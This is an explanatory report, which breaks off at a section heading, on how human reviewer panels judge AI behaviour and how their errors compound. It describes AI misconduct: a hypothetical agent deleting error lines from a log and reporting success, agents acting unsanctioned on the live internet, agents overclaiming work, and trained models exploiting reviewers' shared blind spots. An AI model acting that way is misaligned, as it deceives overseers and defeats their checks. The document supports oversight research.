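# Group discussion, live swarms and independent votes as ways for people to judge AI behaviour

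## What is being judged, and three ways for a group to judge it

An oversight judgment is a rating, a preference or a verdict on the behaviour of an AI system. Companies use these judgments to train their models, to test them, and to decide what a deployed model may continue to do. The people who give them are called raters, annotators, labellers or judges, and this report calls them all reviewers. Sometimes a second model does the reviewing.

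One reviewer can be tired, biased or wrong, so organisations often give the same item to several people and then need to reach one judgment from their opinions. In independent votes, reviewers judge alone, without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines the results. In a group discussion, they give each other reasons before anyone makes a final judgment. In a human swarm, they move towards one answer together in real time, using software that shows each member what the others are doing. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied group judgment for decades, but few people have compared these formats on the behaviour of AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

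### Three cases

A typical oversight judgment is a choice between two chatbot answers. For example, a user asks for help with a resignation letter, the model writes two replies, and a reviewer reads the conversation and both replies and picks one. *DxHF* (2025), a paper on better interfaces for this task, describes such comparisons as the most common way to collect human feedback for alignment training.

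The developer then uses the choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict which answer reviewers will pick. Then it trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. In the usual version, the chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose five reviewers split three to two. If the developer trains the reward model on all five votes, the best-fitting gap d is ln(3/2), about 0.4. If it uses only the majority's choice, the reward model learns the same from that item as from a unanimous panel. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, criticises current practice because merged labels reward a model equally for a decisive choice whether or not the reviewers agreed.

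Major developers employ teams of full-time annotators for this work, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that they generated around 133 million exchanges. If five people discussed each exchange for ten minutes, this would take about 110 million hours, or a year's full-time work for some 55,000 people. Groups can therefore discuss only a sample of the feedback data, or the instructions that reviewers follow.

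A safety label is a blunter judgment. A tester asks the model which pesticides are most poisonous to people, the model names three and adds advice on storage, and a reviewer marks the response safe or unsafe. In a safety evaluation the testers repeat this over a large set of prompts or tasks and report how often the model failed, and the developer can use that figure when it decides on release or on extra safeguards. The figure depends on what the reviewers let count. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instances; somebody had to decide what "confirmed" required. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

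Models now do much of the first-pass labelling, and people review the cases where that fails. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, sends a case to a human reviewer when its model judges materially disagree, their confidence drops below a threshold, or the record supports more than one reading.

The hardest case is an agent's transcript. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running code and opening files, and the transcript (or trace) records every step. The reviewer has to decide whether the transcript contains misconduct. AISI had a real case in 2026. According to its report, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Entries Tagged "AI"*, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Investigators catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by a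 single model.

People can't rely on an agent's own summary to judge its work. In the tests behind *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. But people also struggle to find errors in the full transcript. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checking an agent's work with the standard step-by-step display missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

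Companies use this third kind of judgment to review flagged behaviour. Automated monitors scan what agents do, and people review a small fraction of what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, or one in 2,000. One-off investigations also narrow down a large set of transcripts in stages. When Anthropic searched for cybersecurity incidents in 2026, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and re-identified four incidents that it already knew of. With only 50 transcripts a week to review, five people could read each one, so the cost of a panel, which rules out routine discussion of feedback data, is much less of an objection here.

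### Five reviewers and one transcript

Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database overnight and reports in its last message that everything went through without errors. At step 412, however, it deleted eleven error lines from the log and reran the final check, which passed. A monitor flags the transcript, and five reviewers get it. One of them, Mara, compares the log before and after step 412, while the other four skim that part.

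With independent votes, each reviewer reads alone and states how likely it is that the agent tampered with the record. Mara puts it at 95%, and the others put it at 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The outcome depends on the aggregation rule, which turns several judgments into one. A majority vote clears the agent by four to one. The average is 28%, which also clears it if the threshold is 50%. A confidence-weighted vote counts each reviewer in proportion to how sure they are, and it clears the agent because the others' combined 355 against tampering outweighs Mara's 95. A rule that escalates any transcript with at least one flag would escalate this one. The format records five labels, which anyone can recombine later under another rule, but it records Mara's reason only if the form had a box for it.

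In a discussion, the five read the transcript and then talk. Mara can tell the others to open step 412 and see for themselves. She may also fail to mention it, or the others may be in too much of a hurry to check. The talk may end with each reviewer giving a private final judgment, or in forced consensus, where all must accept one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate procedures. In its sessions with people, two to four reviewers talked for three to ten minutes, and a neutral coordinator opened and closed the session and encouraged everyone to take part. A discussion produces a verdict with reasons that an engineer can act on, for example that the agent tampered at step 412 and hid it in its final message. But unless the reviewers wrote down their first opinions, nobody can recover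 what they would have said alone.

A swarm would put the same five people online at the same time, after they had done their reading. The screen offers "tampered", "did not tamper" and perhaps "cannot tell", and each reviewer pulls towards an answer while seeing the effect of the others' pull, until the group settles on one or stalls. The session produces a verdict and a record of how the group moved. An analyst could see from the record that Mara held out against the other four for most of the session and then gave way, which a four-to-one count would not show, but could not see why she held out. Some swarm software also lets members send each other arguments, and step 412 might come up in those.

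### Questions of fact and questions of standard

People can check the files to find out whether an agent deleted lines from a log, but whether a reply to a customer is acceptable depends on what they are prepared to accept. Social scientists similarly distinguish descriptive beliefs, about how things are, from prescriptive beliefs, about how people ought to behave. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning models with human values, uses that distinction to sort survey questions.

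When the question is purely factual, researchers can check whether reviewers are right. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) did this with AI models as the reviewers. The researchers deleted entries from a log, then compared each model's report with the record of the tools it had used. With one teammate, five leading models found and reported the deletion in all 180 runs. The automatic scoring still made errors. Across the misconduct runs, a second reader corrected eight outcomes, including four where the scorer had given credit to a report that never mentioned the missing entries.

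Many questions about transcripts require judgement even though they look factual. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 agent traces, judging whether the agent had recovered from a fault, whether it had genuinely verified its work, whether the fault mattered to the answer, and whether the final answer was correct. On verification, the reviewer's answers matched the automatic detector's with a kappa of only 0.29. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement and 0 as none. Raw agreement was a poor guide because a detector that always answered "no" would have matched 75 of the 81 human labels. The reviewer could also see the automatic labels while working, which if anything should have raised agreement. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "genuinely", which depends on a standard for what counts as checking.

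Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, measured how much people's answers to the two kinds of question differ, using pictures and forum comments rather than AI behaviour. They made up four codes: an office dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and a forum's comment policy. Each code banned three features. Some online workers saw an item and said whether each feature was present, without being told of any rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any of the three. Other workers saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 workers judged each item in each condition.

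The two routes gave different answers, even though the rule consisted only of the three features. Workers who judged the rule directly found fewer violations, by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was widest for items that people disagreed about anyway. About 63% of the contested meals got significantly different labels from the two groups. Context did not fully explain the gap, which remained significant when the researchers told the first group that the clothes were for an office, or that the dogs would live in small indoor spaces. A company that asks "did the agent delete log lines?" and then applies a rule against deletion may therefore find more violations than a company that asks "did the agent break the rule?" This is a large extrapolation from judgments of clothing, comments, meals and dogs, but a developer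 could test it in an afternoon.

People can also disagree about a standard simply because they are answering different questions. For *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), five annotators separately marked which answers to survey questions people would find socially desirable. They agreed exactly on seven of ten items from an American survey and four of ten from an international one. On two items, about gay marriage and gay parenting, they disagreed because one annotator had applied a different set of norms. Once the group clarified that the surveyed country's norms applied, all five accepted the majority's reading. Nobody had overlooked anything, but a vote would have recorded the difference as one person's error.

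Crowd-work researchers have built tools for both situations. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites MicroTalk, which improved accuracy by having workers argue over contested items, and Revolt, which used workers' disagreements to find ambiguous concepts and clarify the label definitions.

The three formats may therefore not rank in the same order on questions of fact and questions of standard. On a question of fact, one reviewer who has found the deleted lines should outweigh four who have not, so the better format is one that gets her evidence to the others or gives her a veto. Discussion can share her evidence, and the any-one-flag rule gives her a veto, but a swarm that transmits only pull cannot show anyone a line in a file. On a question of standard, the better format depends on whose standard applies. If the company has a written policy, discussion can settle how to read it.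 If the company wants to know what its users will tolerate, it needs to measure the spread of separate opinions, and a discussion that narrows the spread distorts the result. Reviewers of chatbot answers differ in how they weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out, and it is not obvious that any of them is mistaken.

### The question as the UK AI Security Institute puts it

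UK AISI has asked for research on this choice in its *Cognitive Science* agenda, which is part of The Alignment Project, an international research fund. The fund began with over £15 million, and in February 2026 UK AISI put the total at £27 million. The agenda describes a model that knows more about its task than the people rating it. The raters state preferences, with or without a level of confidence, and the developer trains the model on them. UK AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a procedure so that participants with known flaws still produce a good result.

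One of the agenda's sub-problems is whether raters should have the chance to discuss their preferences before they assign a rating ("does this improve alignment?"). The agenda also lists two ways of combining ratings without discussion. The first weights each training signal by the rater's stated confidence, either by discounting choices the rater was unsure of or by discounting raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second pools the responses of several raters and may also weight them by confidence. The list does not include swarms. A separate part on auditing agents describes the problem of a reviewer who must stay alert for rare failures in a stream of work that is nearly all fine.

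For the problem of rater error, AISI assumes that a model's output has a quality that someone could in principle know, even if nobody can see it at the time. This assumption works well for the falsified log but poorly for the tone of a resignation letter. It also means that agreement among reviewers can't serve as the measure of quality, although it is the easiest one to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks. Five reviewers could all approve an output after a pleasant conversation and all be wrong.

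Researchers have only begun to study the question. Carro and colleagues observe that panels of several judges are often recommended but have been little tested. They compared separate votes, confidence-weighted votes, and discussion with and without forced consensus. Their reviewers read an AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, and then judged which of two statements about science or technology was true. The researchers deliberately chose topics with verifiable answers, so the experiment did not cover questions of standard.

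## The case for independent votes, and what shared errors do to it

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers who build AI benchmarks use only one to five reviewers per item. The reviewers normally judge alone, and the majority's answer becomes the label.

The first argument for independent votes is that they correct careless mistakes. One reviewer misreads a sentence and another clicks the wrong button, but they rarely slip on the same item, so the other reviewers can outvote each mistake. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) accept this in *When the Majority is Wrong* for tasks with a clear answer, where the few who differ from a nearly unanimous label were probably not paying attention.

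Separate voting also protects reviewers from social pressure. A junior reviewer doesn't have to contradict a senior one, and a confident talker gets one vote like everybody else. It's easier to organise too, since five people in five time zones can read the same transcript whenever they like. A meeting needs all of them at once and takes time on top of the reading.

Separate votes also record disagreement, so the developer can measure it. If five people talk and then give the same verdict, the evidence may have convinced them all, or four may have given in to the fifth. If they vote separately, a three-to-two split shows up in the data, and the developer can treat that item with more care.

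### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published it in 1785. He assumed a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and voters who are each right with the same probability, independently of each other. If that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority is correct rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

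If five reviewers vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%, where 10 is the number of ways to pick the three. The chance of exactly four is 36.0%, and of all five 16.8%. In total, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, much more often than any single reviewer. With 25 reviewers, it is right 98.3% of the time.

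By the same arithmetic, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate when an item misleads people. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, five of them reach a correct majority 31.7% of the time, and 25 of them about 15%. A subtle failure can easily make careful reviewers do worse than a coin flip. For example, if an agent ends by reporting that everything passed, and the deleted log lines are buried at step 412, most readers will be pushed towards the wrong answer.

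A real batch of work will contain both kinds of item. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but voting now helps much less, and past a certain size, adding reviewers makes the panel less accurate.

| Reviewers | Correct majority if each is right 70% of the time | Correct majority if each is right 40% of the time | Correct majority on the mixed batch |
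|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 80.3% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% | 78.8% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 2% | 75.5% |

On the mixed batch, an enormous panel would get every ordinary item right and every misleading item wrong, for a score of 75%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a later theorem that allows for such a ceiling. Under this theorem, larger groups still do better, as Condorcet concluded, but very large groups are not necessarily infallible. The theorem requires that items people get right 60% of the time be at least as common as items they get right 40% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of rates that add up to 100%. The mixed batch doesn't meet this condition because it has no 60% items to balance its 40% ones, so its accuracy can fall as the panel grows.

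### Why separate voters still err together

Reviewers who never communicate may still not be independent in Condorcet's sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers can't talk to each other, but they all read the same published figures, and if the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will be wrong together. They may also share a theory, for instance that certain market prices are only weakly correlated. Even bad weather could lead them to make the same mistake, if it gives them all headaches.

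The theorem's conclusion is implausible without a correction for shared errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time would produce a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987, a reliability no real electorate has shown.

Reviewers of an AI transcript are in much the same position as the jurors in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004). They all see the same evidence, and the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. If the agent's record omits the misconduct, adding more reviewers won't reveal it. Reviewers also share instructions, a training session, a deadline, and a display that hides long outputs.

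A simple formula shows how much a shared error costs. Suppose n reviewers each give a number, such as a probability of tampering. Assume that every reviewer's error has the same variance, s², and that any two reviewers' errors have the same correlation, r. The variance of their average is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m reviewers with uncorrelated errors would have a variance of s²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

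n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reviewers count as ten independent reviewers if r is 0, and as one if r is 1. At r = 0.3, ten reviewers count as 2.7 and a hundred count as 3.3, so a company that goes from ten to a hundred gains the equivalent of about half an independent reviewer at ten times the cost. Adding more reviewers can never raise the total above 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

The value 0.3 is only an illustration. To measure r, a developer needs items with known answers, because r is the correlation between reviewers' errors, not their ratings. Real reviewers also differ in how noisy they are, and some pairs share more errors than others. The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for majority votes. Even so, extra reviewers will eventually stop helping as long as errors correlate positively on average.

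### Weighting votes by confidence or track record

An obvious improvement is to give better reviewers' votes more weight. UK AISI's agenda suggests weighting votes by stated confidence. If reviewers err independently, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability p is known to be ln(p/(1 − p)). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% reviewer can outvote five 60% reviewers.

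The rule depends heavily on independence. In the database example, Mara put the probability of tampering at 95% and the other four put it between 5% and 20%. If we start from even odds and treat the five numbers as independent evidence, the combined probability is 0.3%, far below the plain average of 28%. But the other four all skimmed the same part of the transcript, so their estimates aren't separate evidence of the agent's innocence. If we average those four on the log-odds scale and count them as one estimate, the combined probability is 68%, so changing only our assumption about shared error reverses the verdict.

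People can also be confident and wrong, so many developers would rather estimate each reviewer's reliability from their record than rely on stated confidence. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published the model that most later methods build on, which treats the correct label of each item as unknown. The algorithm often starts by taking the majority's answer as provisionally correct. It then counts how often each reviewer matches those answers, separately for each label, to distinguish reviewers who flag too much from those who flag too little. Next it re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to reviewers who appear reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

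This needs no answer key, and it works well when reviewers differ in care or skill and make their mistakes separately. But the model assumes that, given the true label, reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose our five reviewers read a hundred transcripts. Ten contain blatant misconduct that everybody flags. In another twenty, the agent deleted log lines, which only Mara checks for. The other seventy are clean. The four other reviewers agree on every transcript, so the algorithm rates them as nearly perfect, while Mara appears to have falsely flagged 20 of 90 innocent transcripts. The algorithm will clear all twenty agents that deleted log lines and give Mara's flags less weight from then on.

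A developer can avoid this circularity by planting transcripts with known tampering and scoring reviewers on those. But it has to plant the kind of tampering that people miss, so somebody must already know about that kind.

### How many reviewers an item needs

The standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k reviewers' average score as kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' scores. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings, uses it to decide how many ratings to buy. In an earlier collection of drawings, two people's creativity scores correlated at only 0.39, but averaging eight people's scores raised the reliability to 0.84. The benchmark needed twelve ratings of each of its own drawings to be reasonably sure of reaching 0.75.

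Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that is signal, and distinguishes it from validity, which is whether the scores measure the right thing. The Spearman–Brown formula counts everything two reviewers have in common as signal. If both misread an instruction in the same way, ρ goes up, and so does the calculated reliability. The same correlation that limits a panel to 3.33 effective reviewers can therefore make the panel look more dependable.

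The largest studies of the question use simulation. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed number of ratings is better used on many items with few reviewers each or on few items with many. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human labels, including ratings of offensive comments and of the safety of chatbot conversations. They used it to generate three sets of answers: one for the human reviewers, one for an imaginary model A that answered exactly as people do, and one for an imaginary model B whose answers contained a controlled amount of noise. They then checked how often a statistical test detected that A was better than B, using between 100 and 50,000 ratings in total and up to 500 reviewers per item.

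On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring the models, and the reliable design with the fewest ratings nearly always had more than ten reviewers per item. The best design depended on how the models were scored. Extra items help more than extra reviewers when a developer only wants to know how often a model matches the majority, as Korn and Welty explain in their summary of the work. A developer needs more reviewers to find out whether a model reproduces the spread of human opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar result for numerical ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, where even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common scores.

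The advice may be different for choices between two answers, the kind used in RLHF. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt in which labelling new items is better than relabelling old ones, under particular assumptions and with a large enough budget. That would suit a company with millions of exchanges to judge.

All of these simulations treated each rating as independent, but in practice the same people rate many items, and their habits affect all of their ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In one dataset, each group of reviewers had rated a batch of 20 comments. When the researchers accounted for those batches, the minimum number of ratings needed to separate two models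 on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, because the original calculation had counted repeated opinions from the same people as new information.

This research is useful for planning a benchmark, but it can't show how many reviewers are needed to get the right answer, because every simulation treats the human answers as the gold standard. Model A counts as ideal because it answers as people do, so a model that noticed a mistake most people miss would score lower for it.

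### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts need fewer votes to judge AI behaviour. They wrote prompts about mental-health problems, ranging from mild to severe and from hinted to explicit, and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing examples. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response, and rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour.

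Agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, was 0.27 overall, against a conventional minimum of 0.40. It ranged from 0.30 for active listening down to 0.09 for boundaries, meaning how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI. The psychiatrists agreed least on some of the items where a wrong label could do the most damage. They disagreed more about suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about attention-deficit disorder.

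Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the overall figure to 0.53, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. By that formula, a panel would need 9 psychiatrists to reach 0.75 overall and 32 to reach it on boundaries. Using larger panels would be good advice if the psychiatrists' disagreements were random.

The psychiatrists disagreed systematically in their ratings for boundaries. One gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient psychiatrist scored 4. The strict psychiatrist explained in the interview that a high grade required the response to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both understood the task and applied a consistent rule, so an average of 3 would express neither of their opinions.

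Jafari and colleagues conclude that each expert had a coherent clinical philosophy and that aggregation cannot settle their disagreement. The interviews support the part about boundaries well, but it is less clear that the disagreement can't be reduced. The scoring guide could include separate questions on whether the AI discloses that it is an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the answers to both. They would still disagree about how much each one matters, but that is a decision for the developer to make openly.

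The wider claim about philosophies is weaker. Only three psychiatrists took part, all trained in the United States, and each rated every response once, so the data can't show how often they would have rated the same response differently a second time. The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scores. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interprets the strict psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign of seeing more danger. If 5 is the best score for harm too, this psychiatrist saw the least harm, and the scores don't reflect one uniformly demanding outlook.

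The study supports collecting votes separately and not averaging them too soon. The clash over boundaries was visible only because the psychiatrists had rated alone and the researchers had kept every score. The researchers recommend escalating items on which experts strongly disagree, and asking experts to declare their approach before they start.

### What high agreement can hide

Reviewers of agent transcripts sometimes agree almost perfectly. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents plan safely over long tasks, such as booking tickets from vague instructions. An AI judge scored the transcripts. To check the judge, two people independently marked 216 transcripts as safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons. They agreed on 210 (97%), and the AI judge matched them on 202 of those.

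Each case came with its own written criteria for safe behaviour. Both people read the complete record against the same criteria, which probably explains why they agreed so much more than the psychiatrists. But sharing criteria can also lead them to make the same errors. If a criterion overlooks a danger, two careful readers will both mark the transcript safe, and so will the AI judge. The 97% agreement is therefore evidence that people can apply these criteria consistently, but not that the agents were safe.

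Chen and colleagues left out the six disputed transcripts when they scored the AI judge. This is reasonable for testing it on clear cases, but the disputed cases are the most likely to contain subtle failures, and dropping them makes the judge look slightly better. Across all 216 transcripts, the judge agreed with both people on 202, or 93.5%.

When faults are rare, two people can agree on a high percentage of cases but seldom agree on which ones are faulty. For *BenchBench* (2026), two people checked 146 test questions that AI models had written and marked those with a fatal flaw. They agreed on 97.3% of the questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.32. The published figures imply that both people flagged one question, only one of them flagged each of four others, and neither flagged the remaining 141. Nearly all of their agreement was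 therefore on questions in which neither had noticed a flaw. Real misconduct by deployed agents is presumably rare as well, so if a company reports 97% agreement on its transcripts, that agreement may also come mostly from transcripts in which no reviewer noticed a problem.

### Errors that a trained model learns to find

So far the items have come to the reviewers by chance, but in training the model produces them, and it changes in whatever direction earns approval. Hilton and Irving, researchers at UK AISI, argue that oversight therefore has to survive systematic human error as well as random error. If people answer a question inconsistently but are right most of the time, the overseer can ask more people. If everyone gets it wrong, asking more people doesn't help, and the overseer has to reach the answer through a different question that people can get right.

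Majority voting can make the problem worse, because it removes random noise but amplifies errors that reviewers share. Suppose a model learns to write a persuasive but false explanation, and each reviewer prefers it to the honest one 60% of the time. If a developer trains a reward model on individual votes, the reward model will learn to score the false explanation about 0.4 higher than the honest one. If the developer trains it on the majority of 25 independent votes instead, the false explanation will win 85% of the time and the gap will grow to 1.7, so the reward for misleading people will be stronger.

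UK AISI's proposal for AI debate assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim by breaking it into smaller questions for people to answer. The other, Bob, tries to refute her, and may overwrite the human answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after his changes, so a claim that rests on a single fragile human judgment should fail.

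The fraction of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions you count. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win may steer towards strange questions, most of which could fall within that 1%. Ordinary feedback has the same problem. A panel that is 99% accurate on a sample of today's chatbot answers may do very badly on answers from a model that has trained for months against that panel.

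Readers of the proposal raised two objections. The first was that nobody can measure ε without correct answers to compare with. The reply was that in some cases a team with more time and expertise can produce better answers to check against, and that otherwise developers might raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The safety margin would then depend on how high ε can go before progress stops, which is more or less acknowledged in the reply. The second objection was that if Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the claim, he can pick the few that matter to it, since they are a tiny share of all possible questions. Alice could then lose even when she is right.

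The proposal is theoretical, and no experiment has yet shown how far trained models concentrate on human blind spots. Even so, it means a developer should care less about the average accuracy of a panel's reviewers than about whether some kind of item fools nearly all of them.

### Would more varied reviewers help?

Defenders of voting can reply that we should recruit reviewers who make different mistakes. If the correlation between errors fell from 0.3 to 0.1, a hundred reviewers would count as 9.2 independent reviewers instead of 3.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats diversity as people reaching their judgments from different sources, so that when one person is wrong, another is more likely to be right.

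Variety can lower a panel's accuracy if it brings in weaker reviewers. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two novices who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, even if their errors are fully independent. Weighting votes by reliability would solve this if the developer can estimate the weights without making Mara's mistake.

There is good evidence that people's backgrounds affect their ratings, at least on questions of standard. Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict how individual people would rate the offensiveness of online comments. Adding each person's demographic details and answers to a short survey about online life reduced the model's prediction error by 22%. A varied panel will therefore contain opinions that a uniform one lacks, but a majority vote can discard them. If a comment demeans a small group and one reviewer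 in five belongs to it, the other four can outvote the person best placed to recognise the insult. Fleisig and colleagues therefore predict the targeted group's ratings separately, so that a developer can see when they differ from the majority's.

When reviewers make the same error on a question of fact, the cause is often the task rather than the people. Five reviewers of different ages, nationalities and professions will all miss the deleted log lines if the display collapses them and each reviewer has ten minutes. Panels of identical models are even more prone to shared errors, and panels of models from different developers may not be much better. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with a human.

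Varying what the reviewers look at would probably help more. One could compare the logs, another could rerun the final check, and a third could read only the agent's messages to its user. Their errors would then share fewer causes. But a majority vote is a poor way to combine their findings, because the reviewer with the logs may be the only one who could have seen the tampering.

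## The case for discussion before judgment

If one reviewer has read the logs and another has rerun the final check, the simplest way to combine what they know is to let them talk. A vote records only their conclusions, but in a discussion they can also share their evidence, and their colleagues can check it before anyone decides.

### What talk adds to a vote

One member of a group may know a fact that the others don't. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. With two facts against the suspect and one in favour, each would vote guilty. If they pool what they know, they have three facts in favour and two against, and may well acquit. No weighting of their separate votes could produce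 an acquittal, because all three votes are for guilty.

Discussion can also expose a bad reason. Suppose a reviewer clears the agent in the database example because its final check passed. A colleague asks when the check ran, and they find that it ran after the agent had edited the log. The colleague added no new fact, since both had read the same record, but the reviewer can now see that the passed check doesn't support the verdict.

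Discussion can settle what the question means, as it did for the five annotators who disagreed about survey answers until they knew which country's norms applied. It may also reduce bias. If most people guess too low for the same reason, averaging more of their guesses makes the result more precise but still too low. In a discussion, someone who spots the reason can explain it, and the whole group can revise their guesses.

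But Mercier and Claidière point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that discussion also tends to reduce the diversity and independence that voting relies on.

### When one person who is right can convince the rest

A lone member who is right is most likely to persuade the group when the answer can be demonstrated, as in the Wason selection task, a standard reasoning puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4 instead of the 7, although nothing behind the 4 could break it. Anyone who has seen this can explain it in a sentence, and the others can check the reasoning for themselves. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues used this puzzle in six studies in *Experts and laymen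 grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, and found that most people, including specialists, expect discussion to help less than it does.

In the ideal case, which psychologists call "truth wins", a group adopts the correct answer as soon as one member proposes it. Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 20% chance of noticing the deleted log lines. If truth wins, a panel that discusses the case has a 67% chance of catching the tampering, because only one reviewer needs to notice it. A majority vote without discussion has only a 5.8% chance, because at least three reviewers must notice it on their own.

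The any-one-flag rule would also catch 67% without a meeting, but it escalates every false alarm. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of clean transcripts, independently of the others, the rule escalates 41% of the clean ones. A group could open the file, see that nothing is missing and dismiss the false alarm.

Deleted log lines are close to the ideal case because anyone can check the log. But a reviewer trained in chemistry might recognise that a harmless-looking reply gives away a step in making a poison. Her colleagues can't follow the chemistry, so they have to decide whether to believe her, and they may go by how sure she sounds. Researchers interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton call a group well calibrated if the members with better answers are also more confident, and they used this measure to predict whether discussion would improve a group's average answer. In a badly calibrated group,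 the most confident members are the furthest from the right answer, so it is a mistake to defer to them.

If people disagree about what standard to apply, such as how blunt a reply can be, neither side may be able to prove its answer correct. A minority can still raise a point that persuades the others, but the majority may prevail whether or not it has the better case.

### One minute of talk in Buenos Aires

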